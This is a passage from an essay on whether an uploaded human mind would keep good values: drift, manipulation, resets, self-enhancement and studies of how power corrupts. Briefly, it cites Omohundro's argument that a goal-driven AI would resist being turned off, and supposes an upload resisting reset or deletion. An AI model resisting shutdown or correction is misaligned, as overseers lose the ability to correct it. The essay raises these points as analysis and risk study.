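In Dai's main example, you are playing a game on a very powerful computer and discover that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Is it all right to switch it off? Does it help to save the game first, even if you never intend to resume it? Does it matter if you can't save it but could recreate the same creatures from a stored number, or if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game, either elsewhere or on the same machine? You might also owe the creatures happier lives than the game would give them.

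Most people have no reliable intuitions about this, because they have never needed any. Leaving the game running isn't a safe default either, because if the creatures don't matter, it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere. An upload would face such questions about its own life, since an operator could save it, pause it or run it twice.

One forum user asked how someone's values could be wrong by their own standard. This user expected to feel indifferent between two completely alien situations, not to rank them at random. Dai had no full answer, but replied that some values seem less arbitrary than others. A value learned in childhood or backed by a deep philosophical justification has a better claim to be a person's own than one produced by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. Dai thought random extrapolations were more like the cosmic ray case. Dai also suggested that our values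 apply to our mental picture of a situation, so we cannot evaluate a situation that is too strange to picture.

An upload that didn't care either way about the creatures in the game still wouldn't be safe, because it might delete a billion of them to free some memory.

New situations can also overwhelm people without puzzling them. Dai worried about pleasures far more addictive than today's video games, power that arrives too fast for a person's moral development to keep up, and arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. These could come from well-meaning helpers or enemies. Dai thought attackers would have the advantage, because they can easily check whether they have changed somebody's mind, while defenders have to distinguish manipulation from honest argument. Cutting off all contact would stop the manipulation but also stop the person from learning. An upload would be an especially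 easy target if its enemies could steal a copy, because they could try one argument after another on it, restarting the copy after each failure.

### Whether people can catch their own mistakes

Dai had suggested that moral and philosophical reflection was one of humanity's built-in safety mechanisms. The forum user cousin_it, probably the person who had proposed in 2011 to upload good humans, thought instead that reflection was the dangerous part and that low-level instincts kept it under control. If a grand theory implies that a whole class of people must die to bring about a golden age, a gut feeling that killing so many people is wrong may stop the believer in time.

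This reply has some historical support, since many of the worst crimes were justified by a theory. But the feeling works because mass killing resembles things people already know are terrible. An upload could delete a million paused copies without any blood or screaming, and it might feel nothing. Gut feelings may also depend on a body, which an upload might lack. Dai's own objection was that instincts learned from a narrow range of cases are least trustworthy outside that range.

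An AI safety researcher in the same discussion agreed that quick intuitions would probably be horribly wrong outside familiar environments, but expected explicit reasoning to do better. People can notice that a case is strange and slow down. Careful reasoning has also worked in settings very unlike those in which humans evolved. For example, someone who has never seen a spacecraft can learn to calculate its orbit.

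A fast upload could make good use of this ability, because at 1,000 times human speed it could spend a year of its own time on a decision due in about nine hours. But knowing that a question is unfamiliar does not answer it. A player who saw immediately that the creatures in the game raised a new moral problem would still have to decide whether to switch it off. There is also no agreed way to test a conclusion about the creatures' moral status, whereas an engineer can test a calculated orbit by launching something. Dai accepted that careful discussion among friends might eventually reach the right answers, but thought that reasoning often goes wrong in the short or even medium run, and that perhaps only a few people reason well enough to get there.

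Dai suggested, more hopefully, that intuition and reasoning could check each other, and that confusion would be a sign that they disagree. This is probably the best of the replies. Most people have distrusted an argument for something that felt monstrous, and have also learned to distrust disgust when they can find no reason for it. But both can fail together. People often reason their way to what they already want, and someone confident enough in a theory can ignore a feeling that it is wrong. Dai mentioned Nazism and cults as cases where people had exploited these weaknesses in others. It is also unclear what someone should do if they must decide while intuition and reasoning still disagree.

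A long life makes small weaknesses more serious. Suppose intuition and reasoning each miss one dangerous idea in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss one in a hundred. An upload that met one dangerous idea every ten years would meet a hundred in 1,000 years, and the chance that both would miss at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. These numbers are invented, and an upload might recover from a bad idea, as people often do. But a safeguard that is good enough for a human lifetime may not be good enough for 1,000 years, especially if intuition and reasoning tend to miss the same ideas.

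### Alone and very fast

Speed would separate an upload from everyone it knew. At 1,000 times human speed, a ten-minute conversation with its husband would feel to the upload like almost a week, most of it spent waiting for him to finish his words. If he called once a week, the upload would experience about 19 years between calls, so it would spend most of its life without him even if he never missed one.

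No study has tested what this would do to anyone's values, but there are reasons to expect it to make them less stable. In Fraley and Roberts's model, people and their surroundings reinforce each other. A sociable person seeks out outgoing friends, who help keep that person sociable. When the researchers removed this exchange from the model, the correlation between earlier and later test scores fell much faster as the time between tests grew. Real data provide weaker support, because a version of the model without the exchange fitted the neuroticism data only slightly worse. The altruists who blamed their drift on losing ties with their community provide some further support, although people who are already losing interest in a cause may also stop seeing its supporters.

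Operators could slow the upload down whenever it talked to ordinary people, but then it would lose much of the speed that made it useful. They could instead give it other fast uploads for company. Uploads of other people would probably be better companions than copies of itself. If a hundred copies lived in similar conditions, their values might all change in the same way, and each would still find the others reasonable. An upload of someone with a different temperament would be more likely to notice the change.

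In *The Age of Em*, his later book about a society of uploads, Hanson expects very old minds to have the opposite problem. He argues that minds grow less flexible with experience, much as large computer programs become harder to adapt after years of changes. Some of people's mental decline comes from ageing cells, which an upload need not have, but Hanson thinks some comes from accumulated learning itself. He therefore expects that an upload would eventually become set in its ways and lose its work to younger copies.

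If this is right, age might protect an upload's values from drift, but the personality studies give only limited support for this. Stability rises up to early adulthood and perhaps into middle age, then levels off well short of 1. In the Dutch study, values were slightly less stable in the oldest generation than among the baby boomers. These studies did not measure the kind of mental flexibility Hanson means. Inflexibility is also not necessarily safe, because an upload would be a dangerous ruler if it kept the values of its first century but could no longer understand the world it was applying them to.

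### Keeping it in familiar surroundings

Dai suggested that an emulation might be safer than a living person if it stayed in a familiar and supportive virtual environment with other people. It would not have to deal with strange situations before it was ready, and powerful outsiders could not manipulate it. Dai meant this for a design in which an AI would take its ultimate goals from what the emulated people would conclude after long reflection, while the people themselves would not run anything.

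This could preserve whatever part of a person's character depends on their surroundings. The obvious drawback is ignorance. One critic gave the example of the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique until he accepted an offer to be waterboarded and quickly changed his mind. He presumably already knew that it was very unpleasant, so a description was evidently not enough. Protected people might repeatedly make the same mistake when deciding what others should have to endure.

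A defender of the idea answered that uploaded people could choose any experience they thought would improve their judgement, and could wait until they were ready for it. This is a good answer for experiences people are willing to have, but it works less well for waterboarding, which someone living in comfort can easily decide is unnecessary. People also cannot always tell in advance which experiences would change their minds.

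Another participant pointed out that the protected people would have the same weaknesses as anyone else if they ever left. The shelter would make their situation safer without making them more trustworthy. It might suit a panel that answers questions about values, but it offers little to those who want uploads to govern or to do research at the frontier of AI, because that work would keep exposing the uploads to new things.

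### Going back to a saved copy

A more drastic safeguard is to return the upload to an earlier saved state at regular intervals, like the "digital resets" in discussions of digital people. If unanchored drift multiplies the correlation with the original's values by 0.98 each subjective year, a reset every ten subjective years would keep that correlation from falling below 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. No other safeguard limits gradual drift so firmly. Resets would not prevent a sudden failure between them, when the upload could still act on a terrible idea.

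Resetting the upload every ten years would erase nearly everything it had learned. A project needing 1,000 years of thought would take a hundred ten-year lives, each starting from the same memories. Each version would have to spend part of its decade studying its predecessors' notes, and as the notes grew, it would have less time for new work. The notes could also carry value drift across resets. If the fortieth version had talked itself into a subtle and terrible theory, it would probably write the theory down as persuasively as it could, for a reader who thought exactly as it once had.

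Resets would also bring back old weaknesses. An argument that fooled the saved copy once would probably fool it again, because it would have no memory of being fooled.

A reset might remove some moral progress. Someone scanned in 1800 and reset every ten years would still hold the opinions of 1800 about slavery and the rights of women. In the German studies, people became more concerned about others, on average, until about 40, so a reset to the age of 25 would undo an improvement that most people make without trying. Scanning somebody older would help, although an older person may find it harder to adapt to life in a computer.

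The upload might also resist a reset, as it might resist deletion, because after ten years it would have friends and unfinished work that the saved copy would not know about.

Ideally, we would restore the old values and keep the new knowledge. But learning that waterboarding is unbearable, for example, changes what a person knows and what they care about at once, and nobody can say which of the changes in the brain to keep and which to undo.

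## Would it stay good after enhancing its own mind?

Values can drift unintentionally, but an upload could also edit its own mind on purpose, and any edit might change what it cared about. The usual reason for optimism is that good people want to stay good, so they would refuse a change that risked making them worse.

Writers on AI often illustrate this with Gandhi. Somebody offers him a pill that would make him want to murder people. He refuses it because he doesn't want anyone to die and he knows the pill would lead to deaths. He might be glad of the change if he took the pill, but he makes the decision with the values he has now.

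The argument should hold for any agent that knows what it wants and can predict what a change would do, because such an agent will judge its future self by its present values. Omohundro (2008) makes the related argument that, without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, simply because it had a goal to pursue.

The argument applies poorly to people, because they can rarely predict what a change to their brain will do. Some patients who take dopamine agonists for Parkinson's disease become compulsive gamblers without having chosen to. An upload that improved its concentration might likewise stop noticing when its friends were upset, and might not realise it had stopped.

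### A million dollars a pill

Even if Gandhi could predict every effect, he might still go wrong by accepting changes that seemed too small to refuse. The blogger Scott Alexander explains how in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Gandhi would turn down $1 million to take the murder pill. But suppose someone offers him $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He would be almost as peaceful as before and could perhaps save some lives by giving the money to charity, so he accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

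Suppose Gandhi starts with 100 points of reluctance to kill, and each pill removes one. He thinks he can safely go down to 95, so he plans to stop after five pills. But after five pills he cares a little less about pacifism, and he thinks 90 would be fine. If he is always comfortable losing five more points, he will reach zero after a hundred pills. He will then be $100 million richer and killing people in the streets of Delhi, although he never planned to lose more than five points at a time.

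How far Gandhi slides depends on how much each pill lowers his limit, the lowest level he will accept. In Alexander's example, the limit falls by one point for every point he loses, so it always stays five points below his current level. If it instead falls by only *k* points, then after losing *d* points he will accept a total loss of 5 + *kd*. He therefore stops when *d* = 5 + *kd*, or *d* = 5/(1 − *k*).

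| How far his limit falls for each point lost (*k*) | Points he loses before stopping |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 50 |
| 0.95 or more | All 100 |

The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that the most dangerous enhancements are those that weaken whatever makes an upload careful about the next change, such as its anxiety or its attachment to the person it used to be. If a pill only dulled Gandhi's love of music, his limit on violence would probably stay where it was. *Technology will destroy human nature* describes a similar slide in mood, in which someone edits their brain to be happier, finds that permanent bliss no longer seems so bad, and edits it a little more.

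Alexander suggests that Gandhi fix a line in advance, while he still has all his scruples. Alexander calls this a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on otherwise arbitrary points. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, which would leave him at 95 points with $5 million. If he didn't trust his oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend and ask the friend to destroy them if he took a sixth. Involving the friend is safer, because Gandhi at 95 points would want to move the fence to 90.

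An upload could do something similar by letting its original control access to its code. But it would be hard to decide where to put the fence. Gandhi knows that each pill takes away exactly one point, but nobody can measure how kind an upload still is. The upload could limit the number of edits instead, but one edit might do more damage than fifty others. A fence would also block improvements, so it would be a mistake if the pills were making Gandhi wiser.

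### Why an enhanced brain might go wrong

In a book chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that enhancing a human brain could be dangerous because its parts evolved to work together within narrow limits, and it did not evolve to be easy for people to modify. Even changing the balance of its chemical messengers can trigger schizophrenia. He expected the risk of insanity to grow as an enhancement took the brain further from its natural design. An insane person who was also much more intelligent than anyone else could endanger the whole world. One of his first worries was that such a person might build a self-improving AI.

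Yudkowsky accepted that a kind person starts with a moral complexity that an AI would lack. But engineers could design an AI to improve itself safely from the beginning, with wide safety margins and several layers of precautions, while the brain has no such protection.

He also doubted that enhanced uploads would arrive before AI. To make an upload more intelligent, engineers would need to understand in detail how the brain produces intelligence, and by then they would probably know enough to build an AI. He compared this to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747 when it would be easier to build the aeroplane. He has been right about the order so far, since AI has advanced far more quickly than brain emulation. But he did not claim to be confident that building a Friendly AI would be easier or safer than enhancing people.

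*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024) gives two reasons why values are more likely to change in an emulation than in a living person with enhanced intelligence. First, much of what people care about depends on structures beneath the cortex, the brain's outer layer. These structures vary more than the cortex does, so they would be harder to model. Second, engineers would have to fill gaps in the scan by trial and error until the emulation worked, and the details they added would not come from a human childhood.

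The same overview discusses "Algernon's law", the idea that if evolution could easily have made us more intelligent but didn't, greater intelligence probably had a drawback. Some drawbacks would not matter to an upload, such as a bigger brain's need for more food and a bigger skull. But if the drawback was a worse temperament, the upload might still suffer from it. The law does not show which kind of drawback a particular change would have.

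### Smarter people instead of smarter machines

Yudkowsky has since become much more enthusiastic about enhancing people. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that making a superhuman AI safe is possible in principle but far beyond today's researchers. They think people a step or two beyond Einstein might manage it, partly because they would be better at noticing when they were fooling themselves. They also argue that humans come "pre-aligned", because the most intelligent people have the same basic social motives as everyone else.

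This proposal is far more modest than the runaway self-improvement that a LessWrong user suggested for uploads in 2011. The enhanced researchers would keep ordinary human brains and would not have to stay sane while their minds grew millions of times larger. Yudkowsky and Soares still say the people should be visibly altruistic from the start, gain intelligence slowly, and work in an institution with good incentives. Even then, they consider it entirely reasonable to worry about a power grab. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a related page, says that people "seem to have a chance" of telling who is really kind, which is weak assurance given how much the plan depends on it.

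Slow enhancement would also be hard in a race. *Existential risk of misaligned intelligence augmentation* warns that even well-meaning groups could be tempted to take shortcuts to beat a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore shut down frontier AI development first.

Without such a pause, there may not be enough time. Many advocates favour reprogenetics, in which parents choose some of their future children's genes, but the children would need about 20 years to grow up. In *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, an advocate concedes that the method is almost useless if AI with general human abilities arrives within 15 years. Even so, the Survival and Flourishing Fund devoted a 2026 grant round to human self-enhancement, according to *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*.

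In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt, 2025) argues that making people more intelligent would probably make human extinction less likely, because making them less intelligent would not help and it would be surprising if their present intelligence happened to be ideal. Benson-Tilsen adds that doing good usually takes more understanding than doing harm. For example, anyone can cut a patient open, but it takes a surgeon to make the patient better. More intelligence should therefore help good projects more than bad ones.

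*HIA and X-risk part 2* collects arguments on the other side, not all of which Benson-Tilsen believes. Our laws, schools and customs have adapted to our present level of intelligence, even though that level may not be ideal. They might be much worse at teaching values to extremely intelligent people, or at detecting their lies and overconfidence. A close group of enhanced people might also make the same mistakes and stop checking one another. Enhancement could also make people more capable without making them wiser. Similarly, a three-year-old with an adult's strength would be disastrous without an adult's self-control.

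One commenter doubted that intelligence improves strategic judgement much, because almost none of the world's millions of extremely intelligent people are working to prevent an AI catastrophe. Many of them may disagree about the danger, so this is weak evidence about their judgement. It does show that very intelligent people can choose very different priorities.

*New cause area* (March 2026) proposed funding enhancement. In the discussion of it, one critic feared "unaligned" superintelligent humans still driven by tribalism and bias. Another expected enhanced groups to treat everyone else as inferior, and a third said that reopening the subject of eugenics would do serious harm.

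Engineers could probably enhance an upload much faster than a child can grow up. But the argument that humans are "pre-aligned" relies on enhanced people having much the same brains as everyone else, so it would weaken as an upload's brain became less like ours.

### Whether intelligence or moral study improves conduct

An enhanced upload might become kinder simply because it understood more. *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) tested a small part of this idea. Volunteers took a reasoning test, then higher and lower scorers played the prisoner's dilemma in separate groups. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. The same pair played several rounds, so players could punish betrayal.

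The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated about equally often at first, but cooperation then rose in the higher-scoring groups and fell in the others. When the researchers made each series of rounds likely to end sooner, the higher scorers no longer cooperated more than the lower scorers. They seem to have been better at recognising when cooperation would pay off. This makes intelligent people good partners when both sides need each other. It is less reassuring about a very powerful upload, which might correctly conclude that it no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

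Studying ethics does not clearly make people behave better either. In *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (2014), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust asked ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other subjects about voting, giving to charity, keeping in touch with their mothers and several other kinds of conduct, and checked some answers against records or direct observation. The ethicists did not behave clearly better on any of them. For example, 60 per cent of the ethicists thought it was morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19 per cent of the professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45 per cent of those outside philosophy, a gap that chance might explain.

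Ethicists choose their subject, so comparing them with other people can't rule out that they would have behaved worse without it. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) avoided this problem by randomly assigning students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The share of campus meal purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among those who studied meat, and stayed at 52 per cent among those who studied charity. Moral arguments can therefore change what people do, at least when the sacrifice is small, but this doesn't show that an upload would give up power after reading a good argument for doing so.

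### Who decides whether a change is growth?

If an upload's conduct changed after an enhancement, somebody would have to decide whether it had grown wiser or become corrupt. The philosopher Derek Parfit gives an example of this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young socialist nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia expects to inherit large estates in a few years. He wants to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can cancel only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, telling her that a man without his ideals would not be him, only a corrupted later self.

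Parfit thinks that the wife could reasonably feel bound to the young man even if her middle-aged husband begged her to release him. Many readers will agree, partly because they sympathise with the young man's plan. But suppose he had joined a violent sect and made his wife promise never to let him leave. At 45 he realises that the sect is cruel, but her promise keeps him in it. Both promises are equally binding, but only the one in Parfit's example protects something good. A Schelling fence has the same weakness, because it would preserve a fanatic's values as firmly as Gandhi's.

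L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) gives another reason to doubt the earlier self's judgement. Paul, also a philosopher, argues that some experiences teach us things we could not have learned in any other way and also change what we value. Having a first child may do both. In her best-known example, you have a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already done it say their new life is wonderful and that no human could understand it. You can't imagine that life well enough to judge it, and you can't simply trust your friends, because becoming vampires may have changed what they find wonderful.

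Paul suggests asking yourself whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become. This is a reasonable way to decide whether to have a child, but it would be a poor way for an upload with power over millions of people to decide whether to enhance itself, because those people would bear much of the risk.

An enhancement might leave an uploaded woman caring no more about her own children than about anyone else's. Before the change, she would probably have called this corruption, and she might be right. But people also reject improvements. A man who despises foreigners, for example, might refuse a change that would make him respect them. People can also approve of a bad change because they misunderstand it.

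The enhanced upload might say that it had finally stopped being unfair to other people's children. Its approval is weak evidence that it improved, even though it knows more about its new life than the woman did, because a Gandhi who had been turned into a murderer would also approve of the change. As a made-up example, suppose half of all enhancements improve a mind and half corrupt it, and that 99 per cent of improved minds and 95 per cent of corrupted minds approve of the result. An upload that approves then has only a 51 per cent chance of having improved, while one that disapproves has an 83 per cent chance of having been corrupted. Whenever most corrupted minds are happy with what they have become, regret will be much more informative than approval.

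Other people could judge the change too, but some of them would have something to gain or lose. A charity for orphans might welcome the upload's new attitude, while her own children would probably be horrified. Outsiders may also share the prejudices of their time, as many people did when they dismissed campaigners against slavery as dangerous fanatics.

The safest rule might be to keep a change only if the earlier self, the later self and a varied group of outsiders all approve. This would block some real improvements, but it is probably better to be too cautious, because an upload can reconsider an improvement later, while a corrupted ruler might never allow another test. The earlier self should be the original upload, restored from a saved copy, and not just the version from before the latest edit. Otherwise the upload could change gradually like Gandhi in Alexander's story, where each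 version would approve of the next but the first would be appalled by the last.

Knowing how the change came about would also help. If the woman stopped favouring her children after years of reflection, and could give reasons that her earlier self found convincing, she might have grown. But an upload that had become far more persuasive might convince its earlier self of almost anything. If she stopped because of an edit meant to improve her memory, damage is more likely.

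### Removing envy and the drive for status

Before giving an upload any power, engineers might also try to improve its character directly by removing envy and the desire for status, which can tempt people to misuse power. One AI safety researcher suggested that anyone who could build virtual humans could probably build them without these motives, but worried that adult social emotions might be "kinda a package deal", so that removing the bad ones could damage the others. Someone who has never felt envy may find it harder to see why unfair treatment hurts. The desire for respect makes people boast, but it also makes them ashamed when they are caught lying.

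Philosophers have debated similar questions about enhancing people with drugs and genetic changes. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that people urgently need moral enhancement, mainly to strengthen their altruism and sense of justice. Like Benson-Tilsen, they think it is easier to do harm than good, but they are more pessimistic. They argue that greater knowledge could allow even a small group of malicious people to cause a catastrophe, so raising intelligence without improving character could be disastrous. A single upload that could make many copies of itself might be as dangerous as such a group.

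In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), the philosopher John Harris objects that people deserve no credit for being good if they cannot choose to be bad. Persson and Savulescu reply that a very kind person who never considers murder is no less free than someone who has to resist the temptation. This reply is convincing if the enhancement strengthens ordinary motives without making any choice impossible. In any case, people living under a powerful upload would probably care more about their safety than about how much credit it deserved for behaving well.

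Harris's other objection is more worrying for anyone planning to edit an upload. He argues that the feelings behind wicked acts are often closely related to the ones morality requires. For example, removing someone's capacity for strong dislike would be bad if they needed it to oppose a tyrant. He puts more trust in education and better reasoning, although the evidence about ethics professors suggests these may not be enough.

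Molly Crockett and colleagues (2010) reported a possible example of Harris's problem in *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*. They gave volunteers one dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effects of serotonin. The volunteers became less willing to approve of directly harming one person to save several others, and less likely to reject unfair offers in a game where rejection left both players with nothing. An upload with a similar change might be gentler, but also less willing to punish a bully.

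A commenter on *New cause area* proposed subsidising cognitive enhancement only for people who also accepted moral enhancement, but admitted that it would be hard to decide who defines moral improvement. It would probably be safer to make moral changes to an upload first and watch the results for several years, while ordinary people could still understand its reasons and a mistake would do less damage.

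## Does power corrupt people or reveal them?

Even a faithful copy whose values never changed might abuse power, if the original would have done the same given the chance.

The most famous opinion on the subject comes from the historian Lord Acton, in a letter of 5 April 1887 printed in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*. Acton was complaining that Mandell Creighton's history of the papacy was too kind to the popes who created the Inquisition. He refused to judge popes and kings with a presumption in their favour. He wrote that any presumption should be against people with power and should grow with their power, because "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely".

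Acton went on to write, in a line people quote less often, that great men are almost always bad, even when they have only influence, and that authority makes them worse. He apparently thought that most of them were bad already and that power did further damage.

### Three claims in Acton's saying

The saying that power corrupts can mean that power changes the person who holds it. For example, a woman might take office intending to be fair, but after ten years of getting her way, think that the rules don't apply to her. She would have stayed fair all her life if she had been a schoolteacher instead.

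"Power corrupts" can also mean that power lets people act on flaws they already had. A teacher who gains power may always have wanted to humiliate her critics, but she would have lost her job for doing it while she was teaching. Econlib's *The Acton-Creighton Correspondence* gives the example of a man on trial for his life in a town where everyone is biased against him. The judge is no more biased than the neighbours, but only the judge can condemn him.

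Another possibility is that people who would abuse power are more likely to seek it. If 10 per cent of people would abuse high office, and they were five times as likely as others to seek it, they would make up 36 per cent of those seeking it, even though power had not changed anyone.

A ruler's biography usually fits more than one of these claims. Robert Mugabe spoke of reconciliation when he became prime minister of Zimbabwe in 1980, and less than three years later his soldiers were killing thousands of civilians in Matabeleland. Power may have changed him, or he may have been waiting until he was strong enough to act this way. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review by Sturm and Antonakis, concludes that power can both change people and free them to express themselves, so its effects may depend on who gets it.

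The difference matters for choosing whom to upload. If power only frees bad motives or attracts people who have them, a good enough test could solve the problem by finding those motives before the scan. The organisers could also ignore volunteers and approach people who had never wanted power. But if power changes people, even a perfect test of a candidate's present character would miss the danger. Testing could still help if some people change less than others, but examiners would have to measure resistance to change as well as kindness.

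It also affects how much we should blame rulers. The historian Herbert Butterfield, in a text reproduced by Eliohs, an online library of historical writing, noticed that Acton's saying could excuse a ruler as easily as condemn him. If power would have corrupted anyone, the ruler was partly unlucky, but a safe candidate would also be hard to find.

### The sincere revolutionary

In a 2008 forum post, Yudkowsky gave an evolutionary explanation of corruption. Suppose that, among our ancestors, a chief who took many wives and gave his children extra meat left more descendants than a chief who didn't. Nobody would have helped a man become chief if he had announced this plan. He could have lied, but people are imperfect liars, so others might have caught him.

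A young man who sincerely believed that the present chief was corrupt, and that he himself would rule for everyone's good, would have been much more convincing than one who was lying. If he found power delightful once he had it, he would have exploited it just as thoroughly as the liar. Natural selection could therefore have favoured people who honestly want to help but change after they win power. They have no secret plan, because their response to power is built into their brains and they don't know about it.

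If Yudkowsky is right, we can learn almost nothing about how a candidate would rule from her sincerity. She could pass a perfect lie detector test and still abuse power later, because she would be telling the truth about her intentions at the time. It would also be harder to distinguish power changing people from power revealing them. Power would reveal a tendency that was already there, but nearly everyone would have that tendency, and interviewing people who had never held power would not show who could control it.

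Yudkowsky's direct evidence is one personal experience. A reporter had written an unfair article about him, and while writing about how that felt, he realised that he could make the reporter look bad and nobody would stop him. The thought gave him an unwanted rush of pleasure that took a few minutes to fade. He concluded that people corrupted by power are not "evil mutants", and that the temptation can be resisted.

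Yudkowsky himself raised the most important objection to this explanation, which is that hunter-gatherer bands tend to be fairly equal and to resist anyone who tries to dominate them. If our ancestors rarely had chiefs, there were few chances for selection to favour this trick. People replying to him suggested other explanations. Some revolutionaries may have held murderous ideals from the start, so they didn't need to change. Minor officials may bully people because they are bored or like testing what they can get away with. Different people may also have inherited different strategies, in which case some would be much safer than others.

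There would be good reason to doubt the argument if the diaries of revolutionaries who became tyrants usually showed that they had planned to enrich themselves all along, or if people who received power unexpectedly behaved no worse than before. Evidence that sincere people get worse after gaining power would support the psychological part of the argument, but it would not show that evolution was responsible, since they might have learned the same habits from other rulers.

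### Giving power to people at random

Researchers can remove the problem of who seeks power by assigning it at random in experiments. The people given power should then be no worse on average than the people without it, so any difference in behaviour between the groups is due to the power. This still does not show whether power changed them or just gave them an opportunity.

The psychologist David Kipnis published an early experiment on this question in 1972. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) describes how 28 business students supervised workers in a simulated job. Half had institutional powers, such as giving raises, cutting pay and transferring workers, while the others could only persuade. The students with these powers relied on persuasion alone in 32 of their 198 attempts to influence a worker, or 16 per cent.

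That result is less damning than it looks, because giving a worker a raise is not an abuse of power, and the other students had no powers to use. It is more worrying that the students with powers rated their workers lower and gave them less credit for their efforts. Only 35 per cent of them wanted to meet a worker for a coffee or a coke, compared with 79 per cent of the other students. MacLellan's small repeat of the study covered 28 attempts at influence, and the supervisors used power in only one of the 16 attempts where they had it. Both studies are too small to settle much.

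Philip Zimbardo's 1971 prison experiment at Stanford is more famous and probably less informative. He randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners, and guards mistreated prisoners. But archival recordings, described by the researcher Thibault Le Texier in 2019, show that the organisers had encouraged the guards to be tough.

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave people real power over other people's money and did not tell them how to use it. In their first experiment, they randomly chose 162 of 478 Swiss business students to be leaders. Each leader decided once, anonymously, how to divide points worth money. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. The leader could give up 10 points so that each follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 at a cost of 60 to each follower. Some leaders could also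 take an extra 150 at a cost of 180 to each follower.

Bendahan and colleagues varied leaders' power by giving them one or three followers and three or four options. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, later ran a version of the same game and analysed the choices of 149 leaders at a European university. The table shows the share of leaders who took extra money at their followers' expense. The figures from Bendahan and colleagues are estimates from their statistical model, and those from Giurge and colleagues are simple counts.

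| The leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

In the original experiment, having more followers and having more options each made leaders greedier. In the later one, more options seem to have had this effect, but more followers did not. Even the effect of more options is uncertain. Giurge and colleagues had excluded 14 leaders because their sessions were too small to guarantee anonymity, and when those leaders were included, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

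Both designs changed the payoffs as well as the leader's power. Three followers shared the loss, so a leader who took the extra 50 points left each of them only 20 points worse off instead of 60. The fourth option was three times as profitable as the third. A leader whose values never changed might refuse to take 60 points from one person for a gain of 50 but agree to do it for a gain of 150. These choices therefore fit the claim that power lets people act on existing motives at least as well as they fit the claim that power changes those motives.

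### Following the honest ones

Several weeks before their second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues used a personality questionnaire to measure the honesty of 168 leaders. They also asked every participant, before anyone knew who would lead, what a responsible leader should do. About 81 per cent chose the default division, 16 per cent the more generous one and 3 per cent the selfish one. The researchers told everyone the result, so the leaders knew what the group expected of them.

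The leaders then made 15 decisions in three stages of five. All began with one follower and three options. At the second stage, 72 randomly chosen leaders got two more followers, and at the third stage they also got the very selfish option. For these leaders, the estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five decisions of a stage rose from 20 per cent in the first stage to 25 per cent in the second and 39 per cent in the third. For the other leaders, it stayed between 13 and 15 per cent.

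Most leaders fell short of their own standards. Among those who had said that a responsible leader would not choose selfishly, 47 per cent of the low-power leaders kept to that standard throughout the last two stages, compared with 19 per cent of the high-power leaders.

Leaders with higher honesty scores made fewer selfish choices at first, but extra power increased their selfishness about as much as it did everyone else's. This is discouraging for anyone choosing a person to upload, because an honest candidate would start out less selfish but be no more resistant to the effects of power. The result is uncertain, because only 72 leaders got extra power, too few to rule out that honesty gives some protection, and the whole test took place within one session.

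Power made leaders more selfish whether they had low or high testosterone, but the effect was larger in those with high testosterone. Mead et al. (2018) suggested that power might also increase narcissism, especially a sense of entitlement, more in people with high testosterone. Dolan (2018), in *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests*, reports that they found higher testosterone was linked to entitlement and a willingness to exploit others. These results suggest that people differ in how strongly power affects them, but it would be premature to choose candidates by testing their saliva for testosterone.

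The low-power leaders could have cheated their follower in any of the 15 rounds, but they became no greedier as the game went on, so holding a little power for longer did not corrupt them. The high-power leaders' greed increased most when the researchers added the most profitable option, which again looks more like a response to a bigger temptation than a change of character.

A clearer test of whether power changes people would give them power and see whether they then thought or acted worse in matters unrelated to that power. Giurge and colleagues came close to this by asking leaders about three unrelated moral dilemmas after they had learned how many followers they had, but before they divided any money. Leaders with three followers relied less on general principles than leaders with one, by about 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. But having more options had no clear effect on leaders'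 reasoning, and those who reasoned worse did not reliably make greedier choices.

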